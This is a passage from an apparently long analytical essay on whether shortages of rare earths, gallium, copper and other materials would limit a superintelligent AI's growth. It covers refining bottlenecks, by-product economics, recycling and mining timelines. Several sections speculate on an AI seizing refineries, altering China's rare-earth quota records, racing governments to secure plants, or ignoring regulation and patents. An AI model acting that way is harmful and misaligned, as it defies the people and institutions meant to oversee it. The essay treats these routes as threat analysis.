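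If this worked, the metals in dispute between China and the United States would hardly matter to an AI. But Drexler's work is theoretical. He calculated how such machines should behave if somebody could build them, not how to build the first one. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, objected that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need too many "fingers" to control them all in so small a space, and the atoms would stick to the fingers. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that living cells already build large molecules reliably with molecular machines.

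Cells show that molecular machines can build things, but they work in water, with soft molecules, and no cell makes diamond. The nearest experiments are modest. In 2003, researchers in Osaka used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back. The US National Research Council concluded in a 2006 review that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient Drexler's machines would be. A superintelligence might settle the question quickly, but it might also find that Smalley was largely right.

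Future AI hardware might be made partly of engineered living cells. Cells can copy themselves, repair damage, run on sugar and compute, and biologists can rewrite their genes and design new proteins. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a device in which living human neurons grow on a silicon chip and send and receive signals through it. So far the device is a research tool with a tiny fraction of an AI accelerator's computing power, and its neurons need constant feeding. An AI might find cells more useful for making materials than for running its mind.

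Hardware made of living cells would need hardly any rare metal, but it would need phosphorus, which is part of DNA and of the molecule that carries energy in cells. Nearly all mined phosphate goes into fertiliser, so an AI that grew its hardware in vats on a large scale would compete with farmers for it.

### Competing for metals or for carbon

The table lists the element most likely to run short for each substrate. The figures are from the USGS for 2025, except those for ruthenium, which are from the IPA, and older ones, which are marked 2024.

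| Substrate | Limiting element | World output | Largest producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon with ruthenium wiring | Ruthenium | About 30 t | South Africa (over 90%) |
| Silicon with molybdenum wiring | Molybdenum | About 260,000 t (2024) | China |
| Optical links and processors | Indium | 1,100 t | China (about 70%) |
| Long-distance optical links | Erbium | Part of 390,000 t of rare earths | China |
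| Niobium superconducting logic | Niobium | About 110,000 t (2024) | Brazil (about 93%) |
| Cooling for niobium logic | Helium | About 180 million m³ (2024) | United States |
| High-temperature superconductors | Yttrium | Part of 390,000 t of rare earths | China |
| Magnetic memory | Platinum | 170 t | South Africa (about 70%) |
| Resistive memory | Tantalum | About 2,100 t (2024) | DR Congo |
| Nanotube transistors | Palladium | 190 t | Russia (about 44%) |
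| Engineered biology | Phosphorus | About 240 million t of phosphate rock (2024) | China |
| Molecular manufacturing (theory) | None known | – | – |

Chips contain most of these metals only as very thin films, so even 30 tonnes of ruthenium would be enough for a great many chips. Cables, cooling systems and motors need kilograms or tonnes of metal, whatever the chips are made of. An AI that kept using metal machines would therefore compete with carmakers and power companies mainly for copper and magnets. A new kind of chip would change that only if it used much less power.

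Machines built almost entirely from carbon would end the competition for scarce materials. All living things are also built from carbon, but it is plentiful elsewhere. A hundred million accelerators weigh about 150,000 tonnes, and the world's coal mines produce that weight of coal in roughly ten minutes. All the people alive contain some 60 million tonnes of carbon, about as much as there is in four days' coal output, so an AI that wanted carbon would have little reason to start with human bodies.

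The danger would come from growth on a much larger scale. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, mostly in plants, and the air holds about 900 billion tonnes as carbon dioxide. If machines took half the carbon in the air, carbon dioxide would fall close to its ice-age level, cooling the planet and stunting crops. Forests and farmland might attract a hurried AI more than limestone would, because plants have already turned carbon dioxide into energy-rich compounds.

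Yen's argument that machines and people need incompatible conditions relies on the chemistry of silicon, so it would also change if machines were carbon-based. Biological machines could operate at the same temperatures as people, but they would need the same water, nitrogen and phosphorus, and perhaps the same land. People would also have little to bargain with, because an AI that didn't need dysprosium or indium would have no reason to care whether China granted an export licence or a refinery's workers went on strike.

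## Whether the scarcity lies in the ground or in refining

Dysprosium and gallium, which an AI's machines might contain, are plentiful in the Earth's crust. The plants that turn ore into usable metal are much scarcer, and most of them are in China. Copper is the main exception, because its smelters have spare capacity and the mines can't supply enough ore to fill it. An AI could overcome a shortage of plants by building or buying more, but a shortage of good ore would require it to mine more of the planet.

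### Rare earths in the ground

Johnston's *Rare Earths* puts world reserves at more than 85 million tonnes of oxides, over 200 times the 390,000 tonnes mined in 2025. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* gives more than 90 million because it includes an Indian government figure that the USGS leaves out.

A country's reserves of rare earths are a poor guide to how much it mines. Brazil has 21 million tonnes of reserves, second only to China's 44 million, yet its mines produced 2,000 tonnes in 2025. The United States has less than a tenth of Brazil's reserves but mined 51,000 tonnes that year.

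On Alden's average figures, ten billion humanoid robots would contain about 9 million tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium. Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Market Developments and the Economics of Rare Earths*, a study for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimate that the four magnet rare earths make up 23% of rare-earth output by weight. If the reserves have the same mix, they hold nearly 20 million tonnes of these four as oxides, or about 17 million tonnes of metal. Deposits that are already profitable to mine could therefore supply more than one robot for every person alive, although today's magnet factories would need 186 years to make the magnets.

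Dysprosium may be less plentiful than this suggests. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium are rarer in the crust than light ones, and there is no reliable estimate of reserves in Myanmar, which mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024.

### From ore to magnet

The IEA describes a long chain of steps between a rare-earth mine and a motor. For ordinary hard rock they are roughly as follows:

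1. Miners dig up the ore, and mills crush it to free the grains of rare-earth mineral. Even a high-grade deposit usually contains less than 10% rare earths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026).
2. A plant near the mine concentrates the mineral, often by froth flotation, in which air bubbles carry the wanted grains to the top of a tank and leave the waste rock behind.
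3. Strong chemicals break the mineral down and leach the rare earths into solution. The plant removes impurities and produces a powder in which all the rare earths are still mixed together.
4. A separation plant dissolves the powder and splits it into individual oxides by solvent extraction.
5. Another plant turns each oxide into metal, usually by passing an electric current through a bath of molten salt.
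6. A furnace melts the neodymium with iron and boron and casts the alloy into thin flakes, which mills grind to a fine powder.
7. A magnet factory presses the powder into blocks and sinters them, meaning that it heats them until the grains fuse without melting. It then cuts, coats and magnetises the blocks.

In some clays in southern China and Myanmar, rare earths cling so loosely to the surface that miners can wash them out with a salt solution, sometimes by pumping it straight into a hillside. This avoids crushing and concentrating the ore, but it can poison the soil and groundwater. The clays are especially rich in dysprosium and terbium. Their rare earths still have to go through a separation plant, like those from hard rock.

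### Why separation takes hundreds of stages

Chemists usually separate metals by finding a reaction that affects one and leaves the other alone, but rare earths offer few such reactions. McCusker, Roseborough and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Lanthanide-Nitrate Cluster Chemistry toward Rare Earth Separations*, explain that the lanthanides share a charge of +3 and that the radius of their ions shrinks by only 18% from lanthanum to lutetium, or little more than 1% from each element to the next. Cerium and europium are easier to remove because a refinery can change their charge so that they form solids that drop out of the solution. Neodymium and praseodymium are next to each other in the series and can't be conveniently separated this way.

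Solvent extraction makes use of the small difference in size. *Membrane Separation for Rare Earth Elements (A Review)* (Ben-Elijah, Lutz-Rechtin and colleagues, 2026) divides it into extraction, scrubbing and stripping. The plant mixes the rare-earth solution with an oily solvent containing a chemical that binds metal ions. When the two liquids separate, slightly more of one element than of its neighbour has moved into the solvent. Scrubbing washes some of the unwanted element back out, and stripping returns the wanted one to water so that the plant can reuse the solvent. One pass separates the elements very little, so the plant sends the two liquids in opposite directions through a long row of tanks.

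The number of tanks depends on the separation factor β, which is how many times more strongly the solvent favours one element over the other. Zulkifli, Shoparwe and colleagues (2027), in *Flowsheet Design and Modelling for High Purity Praseodymium and Neodymium*, simulated a plant for Malaysian clays and used a β of 1.70 for this pair. In the best case each stage multiplies the ratio of one metal to the other by β. Starting from equal amounts, a purity of 99.99% means a ratio of 9,999 to 1, which takes

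*n* = ln 9,999 / ln 1.70 ≈ 17.4

stages. The plant wants the other metal equally pure, which takes as many again, so the minimum is about 35. With a β of 10 it would be only eight. Zulkifli and colleagues' simulated plant needs 62 stages, because the minimum applies only to a plant that feeds all its product back into the tanks and never delivers any. The easiest split in the simulation, between groups of elements that differ more, takes 16.

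A plant that separates all the rare earths has to work through them one pair or group at a time, and may need as many as 1,000 tanks. Each tank is simple to build, but balancing them is difficult because a change in acidity or flow at one end slowly spreads through the rest, and a new circuit can take weeks to settle. Much of the skill comes from experience, as it does in chipmaking.

### Waste, low prices and the move to China

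For about thirty years the leading rare-earth producer was the Mountain Pass mine, which had its own separation plant. From about 1984 the mine piped wastewater to evaporation ponds 23 kilometres away in the desert. Science News' *Rare earth mining may be key to our renewable energy future* reports that the pipeline spilled at least 60 times, releasing some 2,000 tonnes of water containing radioactive thorium. According to the Science History Institute, the separation plant closed in 1998 and the mine in 2002, when rare-earth prices were low. It is hard to say whether the spills or the low prices did more to close the plant, since with higher prices the company could have afforded better pipes to prevent spills.

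Rare earth minerals often contain thorium and some uranium. Concentrating the rare earths concentrates these too, and somebody has to store the radioactive residue safely for a very long time. In 2019 people in Malaysia protested against about 1.5 million tonnes of waste from a separation plant there. The Ames Lab, an American government laboratory, says it isn't clear how well the science supports the fears about radiation, because the ore contains so little thorium and uranium. Such opposition doesn't always succeed, since Malaysia still has one of the few large refineries outside China.

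Low prices are especially dangerous for rare-earth producers because they depend on so few of the elements they mine. Suppose 100 kg of mixed oxides from a bastnaesite mine contains 50 kg of cerium, 33 kg of lanthanum and 16 kg of neodymium and praseodymium. At Johnston's average prices for 2025, the cerium oxide is worth about $86, the lanthanum oxide $33 and the other two $1,104. About 90% of the income comes from 16% of the weight, so if the price of neodymium halves, sales of the other elements will hardly make up the loss.

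Much of the cerium and lanthanum may never be sold. The IEA puts the rare earth market at 194,000 tonnes of metal in 2024, while that year's mine output contained about 320,000 tonnes. Processing losses account for part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

According to Bogmans and colleagues, Chinese producers' advantages in this business included technical experience, existing plants, subsidies, and different environmental and labour rules. China's share of rare-earth mining reached 97% in 2010. Other countries have since opened or reopened mines, and China's share of light rare-earth mining has fallen to 58%. But this did little to reduce those countries' dependence on Chinese refineries. In 2022 the United States mined 42,500 tonnes of rare earths in concentrate, exported about as much, and produced only 95 tonnes of refined compounds and metals.

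The table gives China's share of each stage. The IEA's figures are for 2024, and those from Bogmans and colleagues are for 2023 and 2024.

| Stage | Magnet rare earths (IEA) | Light rare earths (Bogmans and colleagues) | Heavy rare earths (Bogmans and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 60% | 58% | 98%, counting Myanmar |
| Separation into oxides | 91% (all refining) | 88% | 97% |
| Refining into metal | Included above | 93% | 95% |
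| Permanent magnets | 94% (sintered) | – | 90% |

China's share of refining fell slightly in 2025, as output rose in the United States and Malaysia. American plants produced 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals that year.

The two sources disagree about how much of the world's dysprosium and terbium, both heavy rare earths, China and Myanmar mine. The IEA puts their combined share at about 83%, and the other source puts it at 98%. Neither figure can be very exact, because much of the mining in Myanmar is informal and poorly recorded. On either figure, mining as well as refining is a bottleneck for these two metals.

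They also disagree about which later stage is the worst bottleneck. Bogmans and colleagues choose separation and refining, because companies in Japan, Europe and the United States already make magnets and could expand more easily. The IEA chooses magnets in its report, because few new factories are on the way. By 2035, existing and announced projects outside China could mine about 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year and refine nearly 40,000, but turn only 18,000 into metals, alloys and magnets. The IEA's separate announcement, *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026), names both refining and magnet production as key bottlenecks. The difference matters less than it seems, because the IMF study covers how hard each stage is to expand, while the IEA counts what companies have planned. Both expect a shortage of plants before a shortage of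 ore.

### Gallium

Gallium is the clearest case of a metal that is plentiful in the ground and scarce on the market. Schnebele's *Gallium*, another chapter of the USGS survey, reports that the world produced about 900 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025, 99% of it in China. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes, enough for over a thousand years at that rate.

Most gallium comes from refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. They dissolve the bauxite in hot caustic soda, and part of the gallium dissolves with it. They reuse the liquid, so gallium builds up in it. A refinery with the right equipment can extract the gallium, typically with a resin that binds it. At other refineries, the gallium leaves with the alumina or ends up in the waste mud.

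Bauxite contains 50 parts per million of gallium on average, and mines produce roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year. The gallium that passes through the industry each year is therefore about

450,000,000 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 22,500 tonnes

Producers recover about 900 tonnes of gallium a year, or 4%. They could never recover it all, because some stays in the mud, but even a modest improvement would greatly increase supply. A large refinery that handled 5 million tonnes of bauxite a year and captured half the gallium in it would produce 125 tonnes. Seven or eight such refineries could match the world's present output without anyone mining more bauxite.

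Companies outside China have had little reason to produce gallium. At the average American import price of $580 a kilogram, the world's output is worth only about $520 million a year, and eight new producers making about 110 tonnes a year each would double the supply and make the price collapse. Chinese plants can also produce 1,600 tonnes a year, far more than they do, so they could flood the market whenever a rival appeared. Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Schnebele estimates that these countries, Ukraine and South Korea still have a combined idle capacity of about 100 tonnes a year. Since China began to restrict exports, companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

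China's 99% share thus reflects who installed the recovery equipment and kept it running. Geology has very little to do with it.

### Why by-products respond weakly to price

The yearly output of a by-product metal can be written as

*Q* = *M* × *c* × *r*

where *M* is the amount of ore that companies process for the main metal, *c* the concentration of the by-product in that ore, and *r* the share of it that they recover. As with rhenium, a higher price for the by-product hardly affects *M*. Suppose germanium brings in 1% of a zinc producer's income. If its price triples, the producer's total income rises by 2%, and nobody opens a zinc mine for that. Nor can anyone change *c*, except by choosing different ore.

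That leaves *r*, which can be raised more for some metals than for others. For gallium it is about 4%, so more equipment would relieve the present shortage. Germanium comes from zinc and coal, indium mainly from zinc, and tellurium from copper and lead. Once the smelters that handle suitable ore recover as much of these metals as they can, further growth in supply depends on demand for zinc, copper or lead. Even a buyer who outbid everyone else for indium would then add little to the amount produced.

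The supply of by-products other than gallium therefore depends on the financial health of smelters, which is poor. A smelter traditionally earns a fee for turning a mine's concentrate into metal. The IEA reports that the standard fee for copper in 2026 is zero, the lowest ever set in yearly negotiations. Fees for single shipments have been negative since 2024, which means that smelters pay mines for the right to process their concentrate. Fees for zinc and lead have also turned negative.

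Smelters now depend largely on income from by-products. This makes the supply of by-products more fragile, because a fall in their prices could close a smelter and cut off several by-products at once. It could also increase China's share of smelting. China built over 90% of the world's new copper smelting capacity after 2005 and now has about half of the total. Its smelters run at around 85% of capacity, while those elsewhere run at less than 70%. If smelters outside China close, other countries will lose their supply of tellurium as well as their copper smelting.

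### How the IEA ranks the risks

The IEA has ranked materials used in high technology, aerospace and defence by how exposed their buyers are to a supply disruption. It considers how concentrated mining and refining are, whether buyers could switch to other suppliers or materials, and how much strategic industries depend on the material. A metal also scores higher if it is a by-product, which helps explain the high scores of gallium, germanium and tellurium.

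The ranking is a poor guide to how much of a material the Earth contains. Graphite also scores high, though it is a form of carbon, a common element, because China refines over 90% of the world's supply. Refining is also becoming slightly more concentrated for most minerals. Excluding rare earths, the largest refining country's average share rose from 70% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

An AI would have to adjust this ranking to its own needs. The IEA gives weight to fighter aircraft and electric cars, which an AI might have no use for. Tellurium goes largely into a type of solar panel, so an AI that ran on nuclear power could do without most of it. Gallium would probably stay near the top, because the equipment that supplies power to AI chips increasingly contains it.

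### Copper

Copper is not among the metals with the highest scores, but the IEA expects a larger shortfall of copper than of almost anything else. Existing and announced mines would leave supply about 25% short of what the world needs in 2035. The IEA had expected a 30% gap a year earlier, but it has narrowed as projects have advanced in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia. The estimate is more a warning than a forecast, because a shortage would raise the price until people recycled more copper, used aluminium instead or opened other mines.

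The collapse in smelter fees is good evidence that copper's bottleneck is mining. Smelters are competing for concentrate and processing it for free, whereas if there were too few smelters, mines would be competing for them and paying high fees. Building more smelters would only leave more of them idle. Rare earths outside China have the opposite problem, because more mined material is on the way than refining capacity to process it.

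Mining more copper is also a much bigger physical task than mining more rare earths. Producing a quarter of today's copper demand, about 7 million tonnes, would require at least 700 million tonnes of ore every year at a grade of 1%, not counting the waste rock miners must remove to reach it. All the rare earths the world produced in 2025 would have required about 8 million tonnes of ore at a grade of 5%.

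Cobalt fits neither pattern. Its expected supply gap in 2035 has grown from just over 15% to more than 25%, mainly because the Democratic Republic of Congo now limits exports. The country could end that shortage by changing its policy, without a new mine or refinery.

### What each kind of scarcity would mean for an AI

An AI that needed more gallium or neodymium could increase the supply instead of taking other people's. It could pay alumina refineries to install gallium recovery equipment, or have somebody build a rare earth separation plant. These industries are small by the standards of AI companies. The IEA values the yearly supply of rare earths at about $6.4 billion, and adding all the world's gallium would still bring the total to less than the cost of one advanced chip factory. An AI with money and a few years to spare could end the shortage for everyone, and people might benefit,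 since a plant built to supply its robots could also sell to carmakers.

An AI that needed to act quickly would be tempted to seize the same industries. Outside China, only a few companies refine rare earths on an industrial scale, and their plants are in Malaysia, the United States, Vietnam, France and Estonia. Within China, two state-owned groups hold all the mining quotas, and since 2025 producers have had to record every movement of rare-earth products in a government database. An AI that could alter the quotas or the records might redirect the metal without physical access to a plant.

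These metals are also easy to hoard and guard. A year's world output of gallium would fit into a cube 5.3 metres on each side, compared with about 146 metres for copper.

People could use the same bottlenecks against an AI. A government that distrusted one could watch a handful of separation plants much more easily than every mine, and could stop their deliveries if necessary. Shutting a plant down could be effective for some time, because the long rows of tanks take weeks to produce pure metal again. But an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to secure its own plants early, so each side has more to fear from the other moving first when supply depends on a few buildings.

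An AI that needed by-product metals would have another reason to want human industry to prosper. Germanium and indium are by-products of zinc production, and people buy zinc mostly to protect steel from rust. If the AI's actions caused construction and car production to collapse, zinc smelters would close and the AI would lose its indium. It could keep the smelters running for their by-products alone, but it would have to pay for mining and smelting a great deal of unwanted zinc.

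An AI would find fewer chokepoints to seize in the copper supply, and it would gain nothing by building more smelters. Hundreds of mines in dozens of countries produce copper, so neither an AI nor a government could easily cut the other off. But to get more copper, the AI would have to mine more rock and use more land, water and acid, or leave less copper for other users. This would probably lead to conflicts like those mining companies already have with farmers and villages, but in many more places at once. These conflicts would grow with the AI's industry, and more refineries would not prevent them.

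Other metals could eventually become scarce in the ground, like copper. Supplying neodymium for ten billion robots would still be mainly a refining problem. Nearly twenty billion robots would use up today's reserves, and the AI would need new deposits or poorer ore.

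## How fast a superintelligence could get round a shortage

An AI short of dysprosium or gallium would have little reason to seize somebody else's supply if it could end the shortage itself within months, but if that took fifteen years, seizing the metal might look like the only way to keep growing. Buyers of rare earths faced a shortage after China cut its exports in 2010, and their response is the best available guide to how quickly a supply chain adapts. An AI could take some of the same steps much faster. But greater intelligence mainly speeds up the thinking, and opening a mine also takes drilling, concrete and permits.

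### What happened after 2010

Prices had begun to climb before China stopped shipments to Japan. Adamas Intelligence's *Rare earth export restrictions, price spikes and the risk of demand destruction* puts dysprosium oxide at $91 a kilogram in January 2009 and $2,377 in August 2011, a 26-fold increase. It attributes the rise to shrinking export quotas, higher duties, a crackdown on illegal production and the quarrel with Japan.

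*Novel Indicators for the Quantification of Resilience in Critical Material Supply Chains* (Sprecher, Daigo and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs how makers and users of neodymium magnets responded to a shortage. It draws on interviews with 16 experts and on 220 events from news reports, press releases and company accounts, sorted by type, such as opening a mine or switching to another kind of motor. Substitution reached about 10% of total demand a year, and mines outside China added about 4% of the market a year. Stockpiles also helped, and the supply chain recovered in two years. The researchers consider these figures reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

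Recycling accounted for as many events as substitution and improved magnet alloys combined, but the amount of metal recycled stayed negligible. Sprecher and colleagues conclude that a shortage must last quite a long time before an industry turns to recycling.

Substitution and new mines together eased the shortage by about 14% of the market a year, enough to make up for the loss of a quarter of the supply in about two years. That rate would be far too slow for an AI that already bought a quarter of the supply and doubled its purchases every year, because it would need another 25% of the market in the first year and another 50% in the second.

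The shortage also changed what engineers worked on. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found a surge outside China after 2010 in patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them, which it identified with a language model. Industries there that relied heavily on rare earths even increased their exports faster than other industries. But prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed its restrictions after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Buyers could apparently get enough metal again well before prices fell.

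### Using less, or using something else

Magnet makers can often cut their use of dysprosium by half or more with a technique called grain boundary diffusion. Dysprosium is most useful at the surface of each crystal in a magnet, where heat first disrupts the magnetism. The maker therefore coats a finished block with it and heats the block until the metal seeps in between the crystals, instead of mixing it through the whole alloy. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that patents cover much of the technique and that only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the cost. A superintelligence could probably design its own version and might ignore the patents, but someone would still have to build the furnaces.

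Better processing could save much less neodymium, only about a tenth, because the compound that gives these magnets their strength, Nd₂Fe₁₄B, is about 27% neodymium by weight, and commercial magnets contain about 30% rare earths in total. The maker could save more by replacing some of the neodymium with cerium, which is plentiful but makes a weaker magnet.

Copper has a good substitute in aluminium. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, compares the two metals in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 essay series on how fast an automated economy could grow. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 1.3 times larger and heavier than copper ones. Most overhead power lines are already aluminium, so an AI could switch much of its wiring without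 inventing anything, though smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity.

### What AI has found so far

Finding a substitute for the neodymium magnet is a harder problem, and AI is already working on it. The most magnetic energy that a material can store per unit of volume is

(*BH*)ₘₐₓ = *J*² / 4μ₀

where *J* is the strongest magnetisation the material can hold and μ₀ is a constant of nature. With a *J* of about 1.6 tesla, a neodymium magnet has a limit of roughly 510 kilojoules per cubic metre. Ferrite, at about 0.47 tesla, has less than a tenth of that. (Ferrite motors are only about 30% heavier because designers can use more magnet and reshape the motor around it.) A substitute also has to hold its magnetisation against heat and opposing fields. Iron alone is strongly magnetic but loses its magnetisation easily, and the rare earth in a magnet is there largely to prevent this.

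In June 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced MagNex, a magnet without rare earths that its AI had helped design in three months. Researchers from the Henry Royce Institute at the University of Sheffield helped make and test it. The company said the materials cost about a fifth as much as those for a rare-earth magnet, but a motor maker would also need to know how strong the magnet is when hot.

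In 2025 a team at the University of New Hampshire used language models to extract data from scientific papers and built a database with 67,573 entries on magnetic materials. Models trained on it predicted that 25 compounds would stay magnetic above about 227°C. Even if these predictions are correct, the compounds may still be useless as permanent magnets.

Iron nitride shows how much work can remain after a discovery. Japanese researchers reported its unusually strong magnetism in 1972. By the formula above, it could store more than twice as much energy as a neodymium magnet, but it breaks down at around 200°C, so nobody can sinter it in the usual way. The American company Niron Magnetics began building a factory for iron nitride magnets only in 2025. The factory is meant to produce 1,500 tonnes a year, less than half a per cent of world magnet output.

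AI has shortened the search for candidate substitutes. A superintelligence might also predict which ones a factory could make cheaply, and so avoid decades of failed attempts. It would still have to make samples, test how they age and build production lines, which might take a year or two if everything went well.

### Recycling and by-products

The IEA expects recycling to supply close to 20% of key energy minerals by 2040, up from about 10% today. Early electric cars and wind turbines will by then be yielding more old magnets. Robots could take such products apart more cheaply than people do, but nobody can recycle a metal until its owner has finished with it. If products last *L* years, demand multiplies by *g* every year, and recyclers recover a share *r* of the metal, recycling can supply at most

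*r* / *g*ᴸ

of current demand. Suppose recyclers recover 90% and products last ten years. If demand grows by 3% a year, recycling can supply two-thirds of it. If demand doubles every year, the share is less than a thousandth, because ten years earlier the world was using so little. Recycling would therefore hardly help a fast-growing AI, unless it scrapped machines that people were still using.

By-products that refineries now throw away, above all gallium, are a better source than new mines. Installing recovery equipment at alumina refineries would end a gallium shortage faster than opening a mine. But the metal would still have to be purified for use in chips, and the IEA reports that this step relies on only one or two specialised equipment suppliers, so an AI that wanted to end the shortage within months would depend on them.

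### Building refineries

The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years, roughly as much as two or three advanced chip factories. Refineries outside the dominant producing country cost from 20% to over 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run. Their owners pay more for equipment, construction, energy and raw material, and have fewer experienced people to hire.

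An AI company could afford this easily. A mining company might not, because Chinese producers could cut their prices just as its new plant opened. S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) projects that producers will need $75–80 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium in 2028 to produce about 27,000 tonnes. The oxide cost about $74 in December 2025 and $120 in mid-2026. New plants would do well at the later price but might lose money at the earlier one. A superintelligence that wanted the metal for its own robots could promise to buy at a fixed price for years, which would remove most of the risk.

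Several plants are already on the way. According to S&P Global, MP Materials planned to start commissioning a plant for heavy rare earths in mid-2026, and the operator of the Serra Verde mine in Brazil hopes to increase the mine's heavy rare-earth output by the end of 2027. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, but they have paid out much less than they promised.

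Intelligence would probably help more with refineries than with any other part of the supply chain. Much of the delay comes from adjusting the process until the product is pure enough for customers to certify. A good simulation of the separation tanks could replace a lot of trial and error, and an AI that ran several plants could apply what it learned at one to all the others. Construction is harder to speed up. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives one to two years as the typical time to build a factory and about six months as the best current practice, citing Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 days.

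### Opening mines and working poorer ore

Mines take much longer to open. *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) covers 232 deposits that companies found from 1990 onwards. The 203 that are now working mines took 14 years on average from discovery to production. The other 29 have feasibility studies but have not opened, and Manalo expects them to take nearly 30 years, mainly because of permit delays. An earlier S&P Global study of 127 mines found a range of six to 32 years.

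Manalo's description of 30 years as five times the lead time in the 1990s is misleading because the study covers only deposits found since 1990. Any mine in it that opened in the 1990s must therefore have taken less than ten years. The 14-year average is more useful, though it too leaves out projects that take longer than the period studied.

Little of the time it takes to open a mine goes on construction. The Resolution copper project in Arizona may open in the mid-2030s, about 40 years after its discovery. Native American tribes consider the site sacred, courts blocked a land transfer for a year, and the project still needs state permits. In Ecuador, protests by farmers and Indigenous groups led the government to revoke the licence for the Loma Larga gold project four months after granting it. A superintelligence could find ore faster and write better applications, but it could not make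 people want a mine beside their water supply. It could save more time by starting with deposits that companies have already explored.

An AI that needed more metal from existing mining districts would have to process poorer ore. Halving the grade means crushing roughly twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now, although some mines still do much better. Below about 0.1%, most copper is scattered atom by atom through ordinary rock instead of sitting in separate mineral grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Better chemistry might lower that figure, but the AI would still have to break down the whole rock.

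The table gives Binder's estimates of how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need in a larger economy, compared with today.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

A dysprosium shortage would be the hardest to get round because dysprosium always occurs with other rare earths. To get more dysprosium, an AI would have to mine and process 50 to 100 times that weight in rare earths, then store or dump the unwanted cerium and lanthanum. These figures are rough and come from an appendix that Binder wrote with heavy AI assistance and calls less polished than the main text.

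### The seabed and the asteroids

Potato-sized nodules rich in manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific has an estimated 21 billion tonnes of them, containing about 270 million tonnes of nickel and 50 million tonnes of cobalt, more than all reserves on land. They also contain 230 million tonnes of copper, about ten years of mine output. The nodules lie loose on the seabed, 4 to 6 kilometres down, so a machine could vacuum them up and pump them to a ship without drilling or blasting.

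By 2025 nobody had mined deep-sea nodules commercially. Binder considers regulation the main obstacle, since the International Seabed Authority has not finished its rules. An AI that ignored regulation could start sooner, but it would need ships, long pipes and refineries on land. Nodules also contain only small amounts of rare earths. Mud near the Japanese island of Minamitorishima contains more, but it lies nearly 6 kilometres down and would still have to go through a separation plant.

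Asteroids are a poor source of rare earths. Typical stony meteorites contain less than one part per million of neodymium, while the Earth's crust contains 20 to 40. Metallic asteroids are a more promising source of nickel, cobalt and platinum-group metals. So far space agencies have brought back only samples. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission took seven years and more than a billion dollars to return about 122 grams from the asteroid Bennu.

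A superintelligence could design much cheaper spacecraft, but faster journeys need far more fuel. A rocket that changes its speed by Δ*v*, with exhaust leaving at speed *u*, must start at e^(Δ*v*/*u*) times its final mass. With exhaust at 4.5 kilometres a second, that is about 3.8 times for a change of 6 kilometres a second and about 14 times for a change of 12. Asteroid metal could hardly relieve a shortage on Earth in the first few years, and would be most useful to an AI that was already building in space.

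### Fast growth outruns any stock

The world's rare-earth reserves of more than 85 million tonnes would last about 218 years if mines went on producing 390,000 tonnes a year. If output doubled every year instead, the total after *n* years would be

390,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This comes to about 50 million tonnes after seven years and 99 million after eight, so the reserves would run out during the eighth year. Doubling the reserves would add only one year, and reserves a hundred times as large would last less than fifteen years.

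Reserves would grow in the meantime. Mining companies have little reason to look for ore they won't need for two centuries, but they would search hard if they expected to need it within five years. Higher prices and cheap robot labour would also make poorer deposits profitable, which would turn them from resources into reserves. But by the eighth year companies would have to add tens of millions of tonnes a year, and the amount they could find is limited. The top kilometre of the continents contains very roughly 60 trillion tonnes of rare earths, nearly all of it in ordinary rock. If output doubled every year, even that would run out in about 27 years.

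Copper would run short sooner. If mining started at today's 23 million tonnes a year and doubled every year, it would exhaust the reserves in the sixth year. By the end of the eighth year, miners would have extracted about 5.9 billion tonnes, roughly as much as geologists think all deposits contain, including undiscovered ones.

There is no sign that the AI industry's use of metal is growing this fast. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, but newer chips do more work for their weight. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, performs about seven times as many operations a second as the A100, from 2020. If chips kept improving at that rate, 2.5-fold growth in computing power would require only about 1.5 times as many chips each year. The amount of copper needed for cables and cooling depends more on how much power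 the chips draw. A B200 draws about 2.5 times as much as an A100, so total power use would grow about 1.9-fold a year. That is still very fast, but the industry currently uses only a small share of the world's copper.

### Would materials slow an industrial explosion?

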